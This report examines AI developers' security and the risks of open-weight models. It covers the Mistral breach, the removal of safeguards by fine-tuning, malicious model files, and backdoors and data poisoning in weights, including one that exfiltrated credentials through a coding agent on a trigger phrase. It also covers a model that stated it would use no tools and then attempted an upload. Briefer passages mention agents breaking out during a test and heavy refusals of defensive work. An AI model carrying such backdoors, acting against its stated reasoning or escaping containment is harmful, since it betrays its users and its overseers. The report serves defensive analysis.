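Within days of the attack, a forum account using TeamPCP's name offered to sell about 450 of Mistral's internal code repositories for $25,000. The seller said the archive was about five gigabytes and threatened to release it for free within a week if nobody bought it. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted that the post included plausible repository names but no sample files or technical proof. One name, "pfizer-rfp-2025", suggested a bid for work from the drug company Pfizer. Clubic saw no sign that anyone had broken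 into Pfizer.

Mistral confirmed part of the claim. It told the security news site BleepingComputer that attackers had compromised a system for managing its code, TechRadar reported. It denied that they had reached its core repositories, hosted services, users' data or research environments. According to Clubic, a spokesperson said that the attackers had accessed only non-critical repositories and had sent Mistral a sample containing code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing figures. Only the attackers have given a figure for how much they took, and Mistral's statements are the only account of how much it mattered.

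The advisory does not mention the stolen code, so a customer who read only that page would have learned about the infected packages but not that intruders had been inside Mistral's code system. The advisory and the press statements are compatible if "global infrastructure" means the servers that run Mistral's services. Mistral also reserves its advisories for events that may require customers to do something, and customers could do little about the stolen code. Still, a business deciding whether to trust Mistral with its own data would have wanted to know about the breach.

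The archive was too small to contain the weights of a large model. Even with heavy compression, at half a byte per weight, its five gigabytes would hold only 10 billion weights, while the largest models have hundreds of billions. Mistral publishes its flagship's weights anyway. The more serious loss would be its training methods, its customers' documents, or any passwords that programmers had left in the code.

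A new advertisement for Mistral's source code appeared on a criminal forum on 17 September. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* that Mistral denied any intrusion. Amir (2026) observed in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code on offer closely resembled the material from May. Criminals can sell the same files more than once, so the advertisement alone is poor evidence of a second breach. Files written after mid-May would be much better evidence.

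Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reports that Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August and accused them of being leading members of TeamPCP. The police said the group had compromised more than a thousand organisations and stolen the credentials of more than half a million users.

### How much was Mistral at fault?

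According to Clubic, the infected TanStack packages carried valid certificates of origin because the attackers had hijacked TanStack's own publishing process. A developer who checked where the code came from would have found nothing wrong.

The same worm reached OpenAI. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) reported that it compromised two employees' systems, which had access to a limited set of internal code repositories. The attackers also obtained credentials for some other repositories, but nobody had yet used them in new attacks. OpenAI replaced the security certificates involved, so Mac users had to update their OpenAI applications. The security company SOCRadar also reported that two OpenAI employee devices were affected.

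GitHub, which Microsoft owns, lost more when attackers got in through a malicious extension for the VS Code editor. TeamPCP claimed to have taken about 3,800 of its internal repositories. GitHub called that number "directionally consistent" with its own findings, according to Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub's internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (2026).

The same group breached Mistral, OpenAI and GitHub within weeks. OpenAI and GitHub have far more money for security than Mistral, so the breach is poor evidence that Mistral was unusually careless.

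The attackers published infected packages under Mistral's name, but the accounts of OpenAI's breach describe nothing similar. Perhaps OpenAI keeps its employees' computers better separated from the systems that publish its software. It may also have been lucky, since the result depends on whose computer the worm infects and what that person is allowed to do.

### Are newer developers less secure?

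Developers outside the leading labs are likely to have weaker security, because security specialists are expensive and a new company usually hires people to build the model before it hires people to protect it. Procedures for cancelling passwords or separating publishing systems also take time to set up, and they don't help win customers until a buyer asks about them.

Age alone does not explain the index scores. Anthropic has the highest score but was founded in 2021, after Z.ai (2019) and Alibaba (1999). Money doesn't explain the scores either, because Alibaba and Meta can afford any security programme they want. A company's priorities and pressure from its customers probably matter more than its age, though the index does not measure either.

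Counting known breaches would be a poor way to compare companies' security, because a breach becomes known only if the company notices it and someone makes it public. For example, a careful developer might suffer two intrusions a year, notice 90% of them, and disclose 90% of those, so the public would hear of about 1.6 a year on average. A careless developer might suffer six, notice 30%, and disclose 20% of those, so the public would hear of about 0.4. The careless developer would have three times as many intrusions, but less than a quarter as many would be publicly known.

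A clean record is especially weak evidence of good security when a company is young. Suppose a developer has operated for two years without a breach and would have noticed and announced any that occurred. It could still have a rate as high as 1.5 breaches a year, since a company with that rate has a 5% chance of two clean years. If the public hears of only 6% of breaches, as with the careless developer, the rate could be as high as 25 a year.

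Better-known companies also attract more attackers. Even with stronger defences, a frontier lab may suffer more breaches than a small developer because thieves want what it has. But criminals who spread infected packages often don't choose their victims. They collect credentials from whoever installs the package and look through them later, so a small developer can't assume it will be overlooked.

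Public records of incidents also contain errors. *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states as fact that hackers stole 450 repositories and training data. The entry is labeled "AI generated", and the claim appears to come from the attackers' own sales pitch. Incident counts based on such a database could therefore include attackers' unverified claims.

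The frontier labs have had serious failures too, including the OpenAI test in which agents broke into Hugging Face. That was mainly a failure to contain a model, so it is weak evidence about whether outsiders could steal OpenAI's secrets, though the distinction would have mattered little to the company that was broken into.

Most of the graded developers outside the three frontier labs publish less about safety than those labs do, and the models from the four that took the agent test are easier to manipulate. It hasn't been proven that the companies themselves are easier to break into. Many very small teams probably are, because security may be nobody's main job there. For Meta and Alibaba, the public evidence doesn't justify a confident answer either way.

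### What evidence would settle it?

Waiting for more breaches would take too long. If a frontier lab had a 10% chance of a serious breach in any year and each other developer had a 20% chance, a study would need about 200 company-years of data from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The three frontier labs add only three company-years of data a year, so the study would take about 66 years even with perfect reporting.

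Researchers could learn much faster from events that happen many times a year at every company. They could measure how quickly a developer updates its public-facing servers after someone announces a flaw, or how long an accidentally published key, like the one behind LiteLLM's October breach, keeps working. Much of this is visible from outside, so a developer could not avoid scrutiny by ignoring a survey. But these measures mostly cover internet-facing systems, so they would not show, for example, that every employee at a company can copy its unreleased weights.

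Companies could test their internal defences by letting the same team of professional attackers try to break into each of them, with the same budget and time limit. The testers might start with an ordinary employee's laptop, as the worm did at Mistral, and try to copy an unreleased model or publish a package under the company's name. They would record how far they got and how long it took anyone to notice. Few companies would want their own results made public, but the testers could publish separate averages for frontier labs and other developers. The frontier average would need careful handling, because with only three labs, each could use its own result to work out the average of the other two.

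Requiring all companies to report incidents, using the same definition of a breach, would reduce the advantage that secretive companies now have. A regulator could collect the reports in confidence and publish totals. It would also need to know how well each company monitors its systems, because companies that monitor poorly would miss more intrusions and so report fewer breaches.

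## What changes when a developer publishes its weights?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up every protection that depends on the developer running the model. It can no longer withdraw the model, close an abusive customer's account, require a filter or make anyone install a fix. It still controls what happens before release and has unreleased models and users' data to protect. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of their flagship models, so they routinely work under these conditions.

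### What a developer can no longer do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published later that year and that had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. If testers had found the same faults in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version, but every existing copy would have kept working.

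A hub can still delete a model's page. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a government ban could cover hubs and the large cloud companies, which would put a dangerous model out of most people's reach. That is plausible for ordinary users and businesses, but a ban would do much less to stop a criminal group that downloaded the files on the first day.

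A company that runs its own model can check who its customers are, notice when an account keeps asking for attack code, and close that account. Once people run the weights on their own machines, the developer receives no logs and may never learn that someone has misused the model.

Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. A developer can publish one alongside the weights, and honest users may well switch it on, but anyone else can run the model without it.

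Once weights are published, a correction reaches only the people who choose to install it, often after a third party has updated its own version of the model. If DeepSeek corrected its October model, users of the popular compressed copy would have to wait for the academic group that made the copy to compress the corrected model, and then notice that the new copy existed.

A developer that also sells access to its model keeps all these controls over its own service. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that Z.ai can guard the version it hosts, but that these safeguards don't protect anyone from a copy running elsewhere.

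The licence is the one control that still formally applies after the weights are downloaded, and developers disagree about how restrictive it should be. Moonshot put a more restrictive licence on Kimi K3 than on K2, according to RedMonk's *open weight models* (2026), while Alibaba released a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence and kept commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-weight version. A licence can influence a company that has lawyers and a reputation, but other users may ignore it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models.

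Users can tamper with closed models too. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers removed safeguards that way. But the developer can inspect the training data and close the customer's account. Publishing a model's weights can also make a developer's closed products less secure, because attackers may use an open model to look for flaws in a similar closed one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns.

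### What it can still do before release

Until it publishes the weights, the developer has as much control as a frontier lab. It can decide what the model learns, test the model for as long as it likes, and choose not to publish. It needs a secure release process, and it has as much reason as a closed developer to protect its next model and its customers' records.

An open-weight model is harder to test than a closed one, because the tester has to consider what other people could turn it into. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging such a model by the most dangerous abilities that a well-resourced group could draw out of it through further training. By that standard, a model that would be acceptable behind a monitored service might be too dangerous to publish. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that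 works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which had no published safety framework of its own in June, according to the AI Safety Index. It offers general guidance for developers and does not commit Z.ai to any particular test.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how the company's researchers played a well-funded attacker. They removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for being helpful whatever the request. They also tried to make it as capable as possible at biology and hacking by training it on selected material, teaching it to use a web browser and a command line, and letting it make several attempts at a problem and keep the best. Overall, the altered model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model. But o3 ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor its use, so this comparison doesn't settle how much the release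 helped attackers. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which is closer to the choice an attacker would have had.

Marginal risk is the difference between what attackers can do with a new model and what they could already do. It is worth measuring, but it can hide a growing danger if each developer compares its model only with the last one released. Suppose each new model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the best one already available. Each release looks harmless, but after ten of them the danger has grown by 63%. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

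Few developers seem to test open models this way. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. In May, RAND, an American research institute, published a broader review by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They argue that most existing tests are designed for closed models, and propose "proportional" tests that account for the extra risks of publishing weights. Of the 37 families of open-weight models they examined, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four of the review's criteria and most met none.

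A developer that tested privately and published nothing would probably do badly in such a review. The result still matters, because a customer can't rely on a test that nobody has described. The two findings are also not fully independent, because Stephen Casper worked on both papers.

Developers can also publish in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk that people would use it for harm as well as good. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners try the model in controlled settings, then opened access more widely through its online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai could still have decided to withhold the weights during the early stages. In this account, which comes from Z.ai itself, the company doesn't say what result would have led it to do so.

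Some researchers hope to make partial release permanent by giving users most of the model and keeping a few of its layers on the developer's server. Users would then need the developer's cooperation for every answer. The constant traffic between user and server slows the model down, and Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, at least in the small models that researchers have tried. Another approach would be to publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, and DeepSeek's October model has 763 billion.

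### How hard is it to remove the safeguards?

A published model keeps its trained refusals because they are part of the weights, but anyone who can change the weights can try to train the refusals away. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* puts the number of models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000.

In fine-tuning, a program repeatedly shows the model examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time so that the model's answers come closer to them. An attacker uses examples in which the model complies with harmful requests. Tse and colleagues note that the attacker does not have to write these examples, because earlier researchers got a safety-trained model to produce them.

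Casper and colleagues report that dozens of these steps have repeatedly been enough to undo the best safety training, as well as "unlearning", further training meant to erase dangerous knowledge. Papers that propose a new defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked such defences, the best withstood several hundred steps. The two figures are hard to compare, since one step can use many examples (300 steps of 16 examples each would use 4,800), but the defences have clearly done worse when people other than their inventors tested them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

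Unlearning seems to fail because it mostly hides dangerous knowledge without removing it. In work that Tse and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Ten such examples could hardly have taught the model a dangerous subject from scratch, so the knowledge must still have been there.

The more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In experiments on bioweapons-related knowledge, models trained on filtered data withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. One filtering system used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. Filtering whole fields of science appears to work better than filtering for simpler tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. OpenAI also tried filtering with gpt-oss but found that it made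 little difference.

A model trained on well-filtered data can still use information that someone gives it. In the same experiments, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper. The missing knowledge may still make it harder for a model to find the right paper, as it does for a person, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

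Filtering is the best available safeguard, but it is harder to apply to cyberattacks than to some other dangers because hacking and defending computers draw on much the same knowledge. A developer that removed the knowledge needed for hacking would probably make the model worse at defence too, and perhaps at ordinary programming.

Attacks are also cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The largest models need much more computing power, which keeps casual users from altering them. But one skilled team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else to download, so a safeguard has to withstand the most capable attacker who is willing to share the altered model.

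Comparisons between defences are still poor. FAR.AI and the University of Waterloo built *TamperBench* (2026), a testing tool, because researchers had proposed many defences and measured each in a different way. The team tested 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. The safeguards of all 21 could be defeated, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compared models with and without their safeguards, from half a billion weights to 405 billion, and found that removing the safeguards released more dangerous ability in the larger models.

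### What passes to the organisation that runs the model

Most organisations that run an open-weight model don't intend to misuse it, but they take on security work that a closed provider would have done for them. Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on this in October 2026. The table lists the main duties, based on Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

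| Task | With a closed model | With an open-weight model run in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Making sure it is the right model | The provider runs its own copy | Check the file's digital signature, and record an unsigned file as an open risk |
| Stopping harmful requests and answers | The provider usually supplies filters | Choose, install and maintain filters |
| Noticing abuse | The provider monitors accounts | Restrict access, limit the number of requests and have people oversee the system |
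| Responding to new attacks | The provider updates its service | Watch for reported flaws, new variants and changes to the repository, and update the filters |

The guidance puts checking the file ahead of testing the model because tests can show how a model behaves but not where it came from. The model's origin matters if someone has planted a backdoor. The check works only if the original developer signed the file.

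An organisation can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests without making it worse at ordinary tasks. For example, a retailer that fine-tunes a model on old customer emails might see better replies and have no reason to suspect that the model has also become easier to misuse. The retailer would have to repeat the safety tests to find out, and many companies will not think to do so.

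Microsoft and NVIDIA expect new attacks to arrive faster than new weights, so they strongly emphasise filters and access rules that an organisation can change in a day. A large bank can staff this work, but a company with ten employees probably can't. The smaller company may be safer paying a host to do it, although it then depends on the host's honesty and competence.

### How quickly do open models catch up?

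The time open models take to catch up with closed ones roughly measures how long a frontier lab's safeguards limit criminals' use of a new ability and how long defenders have to prepare.

Casper and colleagues cite estimates of a 6 to 12 month lag, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at only several months. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. That estimate covers only two models, and the lag may be different in other areas such as biology. Test scores also don't account for practical limits, such as whether an attacker can afford the computers to run the model.

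The nonprofit SaferAI tested models' cyber and biology abilities and whether they refused risky tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by only a few months in these tests, The Next Web reported. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks, so an attacker would not have needed to remove any safeguards against them.

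Firefox's programmers publish the source code of a security fix before all users have received the update, so an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. In a report of 29 October listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers could respond by shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would help protect users whichever model an attacker used.

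Open models may also catch up by learning from closed ones. In distillation, a developer collects many of another model's answers and trains its own model on them. The new model gains some of the closed model's ability, even though the closed model's weights stay secret. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that others had distilled its models on a large scale. The White House has accused Moonshot of copying American models this way for Kimi K3, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones*.

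SiliconANGLE reported strong suspicions of industrial-scale distillation, but no evidence that K3 had learned from Anthropic's Mythos. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter by comparing the models' answers, because a model could pick up another's habits from the AI-written text now common on the web. Distillation also has legitimate uses, such as making a small, cheap model from a large one, and NVIDIA defended the practice in an open letter. A closed lab can look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, but a developer has no way of seeing this once it has published its weights.

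### The case for publishing

Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in is the best recent example of an open model helping a defender. The company turned to a compressed version of GLM-5.2 only after Claude models had refused much of the work, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). GLM-5.2 was useful because of its failure to refuse risky tasks, which SaferAI counted against it. A closed lab could solve part of the refusal problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, but an organisation under attack may not have time to apply.

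Running a model locally also keeps data on the premises, so a hospital can analyse patients' records without sending them to another company. A drone that runs its own model can keep working when it loses its connection. These benefits don't require a frontier model, so they most strongly support publishing smaller, less dangerous models.

Publishing weights also helps outside researchers. Most of the studies in CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* that fine-tuned a model or examined its internal workings needed the weights, while researchers using closed models did little besides prompt them. Much of what is known about removing safeguards comes from experiments on open models, and developers of closed models can use those findings too.

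Brookings argues that open systems are easier to evaluate because anyone can examine them. Open weights do make it easier to run experiments on a model, but reading the weights reveals little, and developers usually keep the training data secret. Public access also doesn't make a flaw less dangerous if nobody has the time or money to look for it.

Some of the loudest support for open weights comes from companies with a financial interest in them. Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026) reported that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft had signed a July statement by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in favour of open weights. NVIDIA sells the chips that run these models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers to run them on. Neither these interests nor the breadth of support shows whether the argument is right. Futurum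 Group warned buyers that the long membership list of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that NVIDIA supports, is little evidence that open models are the safer choice for defence.

The argument that publishing weights reduces dependence on developers is harder to dismiss. A business that relies on a closed model has to accept the seller's prices, rule changes and decisions to withdraw a product, while one with its own copy of the weights can keep using the same model for years because the developer can't recall it. If only a few companies could offer capable models, they would also have great influence over who may use AI and for what.

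Publishing weights doesn't remove this concentration entirely. A fault in one of Alibaba's widely adapted Qwen models, for example, could pass to many of the models built on it. Alibaba could publish a corrected version, but the developers of those models would each have to rebuild their own.

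## Can a downloaded model be malicious, and would anyone notice?

A downloaded model can be malicious in two ways. Its file may contain hostile code that runs when someone loads it, or the file may load safely but the weights may contain a backdoor that activates on a trigger the attacker chose. Scanners catch much of the hostile code and have found hundreds of models carrying it. Backdoors are much harder to detect, but the clearest examples so far are demonstrations by researchers.

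Hostile code in a model file can take over a computer as soon as the file loads, even if nobody asks the model a question. A backdoor in the model may stay inactive for months, and it can do only what the model can do. A backdoored chatbot might give bad advice, while a backdoored coding agent that reads files and runs commands could steal passwords.

### How a model file can run code

Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call a Python function. Legitimate files use this to recreate complicated objects. An attacker can make a file that calls a function for running system commands, and Python will make that call while loading the file.

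Model weights are only numbers, so a file can store them without including any code for Python to run. Hugging Face's safetensors format does this with a short header, which lists the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers.

But safetensors protects only the weights file, and a model usually comes with several others. Some models with unusual designs need their own Python code, which Hugging Face's Transformers library will run if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. An attacker could hide hostile code in those Python files and leave the weights alone. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites research on configuration files that run code during loading without any change to the weights. Templates, which arrange a conversation into the form a model expects, can carry hidden instructions.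 The program that serves the model may also have flaws that an attacker can exploit whatever format the weights are in.

Safetensors doesn't change what a model has learned either. If the weights contain a backdoor, saving them in a safer format preserves it exactly.

### Where flagged models end up

Nguyen, Le and Babar, who had earlier analysed developers' security complaints, studied whether people still use models that a scanner has flagged. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI, a security company whose scanner the hub uses, had flagged as of January 2026. Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, so it had flagged at most about 1.2% of what it scanned.

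The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They also used Hugging Face's records to find models built on the flagged ones, and apps on the site that used them.

| Where the flagged models turned up | Number of flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
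| As the starting point for other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, with 22,963 downloads |
| Apps on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

The number of derived models is a minimum because it relies on people stating which model they started from. The scanner had also flagged 43 of the 419 derived models that the researchers found.

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub repositories. People had built 24 other models on it, and only four of those had switched from the older format to safetensors.

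Fine-tuning normally saves the weights to a new file, so hostile code in the original file doesn't usually pass to the new one. That code mainly endangers anyone who loads the original, including the person doing the fine-tuning. A backdoor in the weights can spread further because the new model starts from the same weights and may keep the hidden behaviour.

A flag doesn't prove that anyone meant harm, because the scanner may flag a file just because it could run code. The flagged model with the most mentions on GitHub is one that Hugging Face itself uses to test software, and the one with the most derived models is YOLO11, from Ultralytics.

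Nguyen and colleagues then examined how programs load these models. In 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code, they found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the scanner's warning. Of these, 533 involved unsafe loading of saved objects. In 272 of the 533, the program used a loading function that the researchers classed as having no safeguard. In the other 261, the programmer had left out or turned off an available safeguard. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of the model's hash or origin.

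These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. PyTorch, a popular library for building and running models, has blocked most code in pickle files by default since early 2025, so a program that leaves out the safety setting is mainly at risk if it uses an older version. The researchers didn't run the programs, so they don't know how many of these places are ever reached. But the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name as they run.

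### How many models are malicious?

JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) counted 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. Their hostile code included "reverse shells", which connect the victim's computer to an attacker who can then control it, and programs that steal credentials. JFrog sells tools that scan for such files, so it benefits if customers are worried.

JFrog counted 1.4 million new models on Hugging Face in 2025 and found 495 malicious models, or about one for every 2,800 new models. This ratio is only a rough guide to the true rate, because JFrog's scanner may miss malicious files and some of the 495 may date from before 2025. Protect AI's list is 34 times as long, apparently mainly because it also includes files that have dangerous features but carry no actual attack.

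The number of malicious files is also a poor measure of the harm they do. JFrog points out that in one attack on ordinary software, eight packages leaked 83,000 secrets, while another campaign published about 80,000 packages that did nothing directly to users. Most Hugging Face repositories have hardly any downloads, so many malicious models may never have had a victim.

An attacker with a developer's publishing token could reach far more people. JFrog found 524 Hugging Face access tokens accidentally left in public software files, and 454 of them still worked. Some tokens, however, only give read access.

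### Backdoors in the weights

To create a backdoor, an attacker trains a model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples that pair a trigger with a harmful answer. The model learns both, and it behaves normally for nearly everyone because very few users will ever enter the trigger.

In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery showed that a downloaded model can be malicious by altering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. According to Help Net Security, the researchers needed only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. They ran the altered model through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a project that contained credentials. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* reports that the model sent the credentials out as soon as a trigger phrase appeared.

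The experiment shows that a backdoor can do the same damage as ordinary malware if an agent lets the model act on a computer. It used one small model in one setup, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed elsewhere. The title refers to "abliterated" models, which have been altered to stop them refusing requests. ProjectDiscovery chose them because wanting such a model is the most common reason people download altered weights without checking them, but the same attack could work with any fine-tuned or merged model.

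Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe showed that a backdoor can also occupy a very small part of a model. Their attack, BadEngram, alters a built-in memory that helps some newer models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, recall what they learned in training. Help Net Security reported that the attack changed about 0.02% of the model's weights in a controlled experiment, and that the researchers confined a backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a separate test.

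In a model with 763 billion weights, like DeepSeek's October release, 0.02% would still be about 150 million weights. The result shows that an attacker can leave nearly all of a model untouched, so a check of a few random parts would probably miss the change.

A backdoor can also enter through training data, without the person training the model knowing. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tested how much bad data this takes. She fine-tuned an open-weight model, and after ten poisoned examples it reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let attackers run commands on someone else's machine. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the work took about an hour and cost under $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

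Paxton-Fear controlled the fine-tuning herself. An outsider would have to get the ten examples into someone else's data, which is plausible if a developer collects examples from the web or buys them from a contractor. Her result doesn't show that ten documents could poison a model trained from scratch, since ten examples are a much larger share of a small fine-tuning set than of the text used in the original training.

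The original developer may be honest in all these cases. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, which gives more people a chance to add a backdoor and makes it harder to work out who did.

### What can each check find?

Scanning a model's files is the best established check, and it works mainly against hostile code. A scanner can read the instructions in a pickle file without running them and look for calls to dangerous functions. Attackers can evade the scanner by calling a dangerous function that it doesn't recognise as dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which hidden attacks got past PickleScan, a scanner for pickle files, and they also cite flaws in PickleScan that let malicious models through.

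False alarms are the other problem, because harmless pickle files call functions too. Suppose one model in 2,800 is malicious, as JFrog's count suggests, and a scanner catches 90% of malicious models but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of a million models, it would catch about 320 malicious ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct. People who see that many false alarms tend to ignore warnings.

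JFrog claims that its technology reduced false positives by 96%. In this example, that would leave about 400 false alarms, and 45% of the warnings would be right. This would be a large improvement, but the 96% is the vendor's own figure, and it doesn't measure how many malicious files the scanner misses.

Many organisations don't scan the models they download. In JFrog's survey of 1,508 software and security professionals, 97% claimed to have certified governance of their models, but only 40% used tools to detect malicious packages. Even a perfect file scanner would miss a backdoor in a safetensors model, because the backdoor is in the model's weights.

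Behavioural tests, in which people give the model many prompts and examine its answers, can find faults that appear often but are poor at finding a rare trigger. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including it. The tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance, and would still have to recognise the harmful answer. The attacker knows the trigger and can put it in a web page or document that the model will read.

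A model that passes 10,000 tests may be reliable in ordinary use and still contain a backdoor, and more tests of the same kind would hardly help to find it.

A defender can also search for the trigger itself. There are 10²⁰ ways to choose five words in order from a vocabulary of 10,000, and trying them all at a million a second would take about three million years. A practical search therefore has to use clues from the model. For example, models memorise some of their training text, so a defender might be able to extract pieces of the poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies several properties of backdoored models that could form the basis of a practical scanner.

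Such scanners will need large trials. If one raised no false alarms on 50 clean models, its actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%, or nearly 60,000 false alarms per million clean models. A bank checking three models before choosing one might accept that rate, but Hugging Face could not investigate that many alarms.

A backdoor's trigger may be a concept rather than a particular phrase. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher planted the same concept-triggered backdoor in five major models, using one small fine-tune for each. The model had to recognise the concept from many small cues, so a defender would have no fixed text to search for. The result was the same in every model the researcher validated. Concept triggers are harder to train, though, because the model may respond to the wrong cue. A clumsy attacker's backdoor might then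 activate by accident and be exposed.

Inspecting a model's weights works best when the defender has a trusted original. If a download is supposed to be an exact copy, comparing the two files' hashes will expose any change, even one as small as BadEngram's. The comparison is much less useful when the uploader says they have altered the model. Someone who downloads an abliterated model expects its weights to differ from the original, and can't tell from the weights alone which changes removed the refusals and which, if any, added a backdoor.

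Defenders might also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Huang and colleagues tried this in an August 2026 study of agents that use tools, without knowing the trigger. Vaughan (2026), a software blogger, calls the results encouraging but incomplete. A company that tried this would have trouble confirming that it worked, because it wouldn't know which trigger to test.

For now, the most practical protection is to limit what the model can do and monitor what it tries to do. An agent that can't reach the company's passwords can't send them to anyone, whatever its weights contain. This wouldn't stop a backdoor like Paxton-Fear's, which does its damage through code the user asked for. Someone has to notice the flaw in that code, but 23% of developers in JFrog's survey said they would accept a security fix suggested by AI after only a quick review.

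### Has anyone found a backdoor in use?

In October 2026, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at first looked as if it might be malicious. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, had asked it to write a rule for detecting attacks. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools, but then tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud. Cohere's sandbox, an isolated environment for running the model, blocked the connection. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, found no evidence that any data had got out.

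The suspicion was understandable because Alibaba makes the model and owns the cloud service. In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point describes replaying the moment 64 times to see what the model would do. The destinations varied, according to Wes.

The variation counts against a deliberate backdoor. Someone stealing data would normally send it to an address they control, while a model making an error might generate a different plausible address each time. A test string would also be worthless to a thief. Alibaba may simply have trained its model on a lot of its own technical documentation. A backdoor is still possible, since an attacker could use several addresses, but a model error is more likely.

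The sandbox stopped the upload without anyone having to decide what the model intended, so it was useful whichever explanation is right. Cohere would have learned much less from the model's stated reasoning, which was wrong about what the model was going to do.

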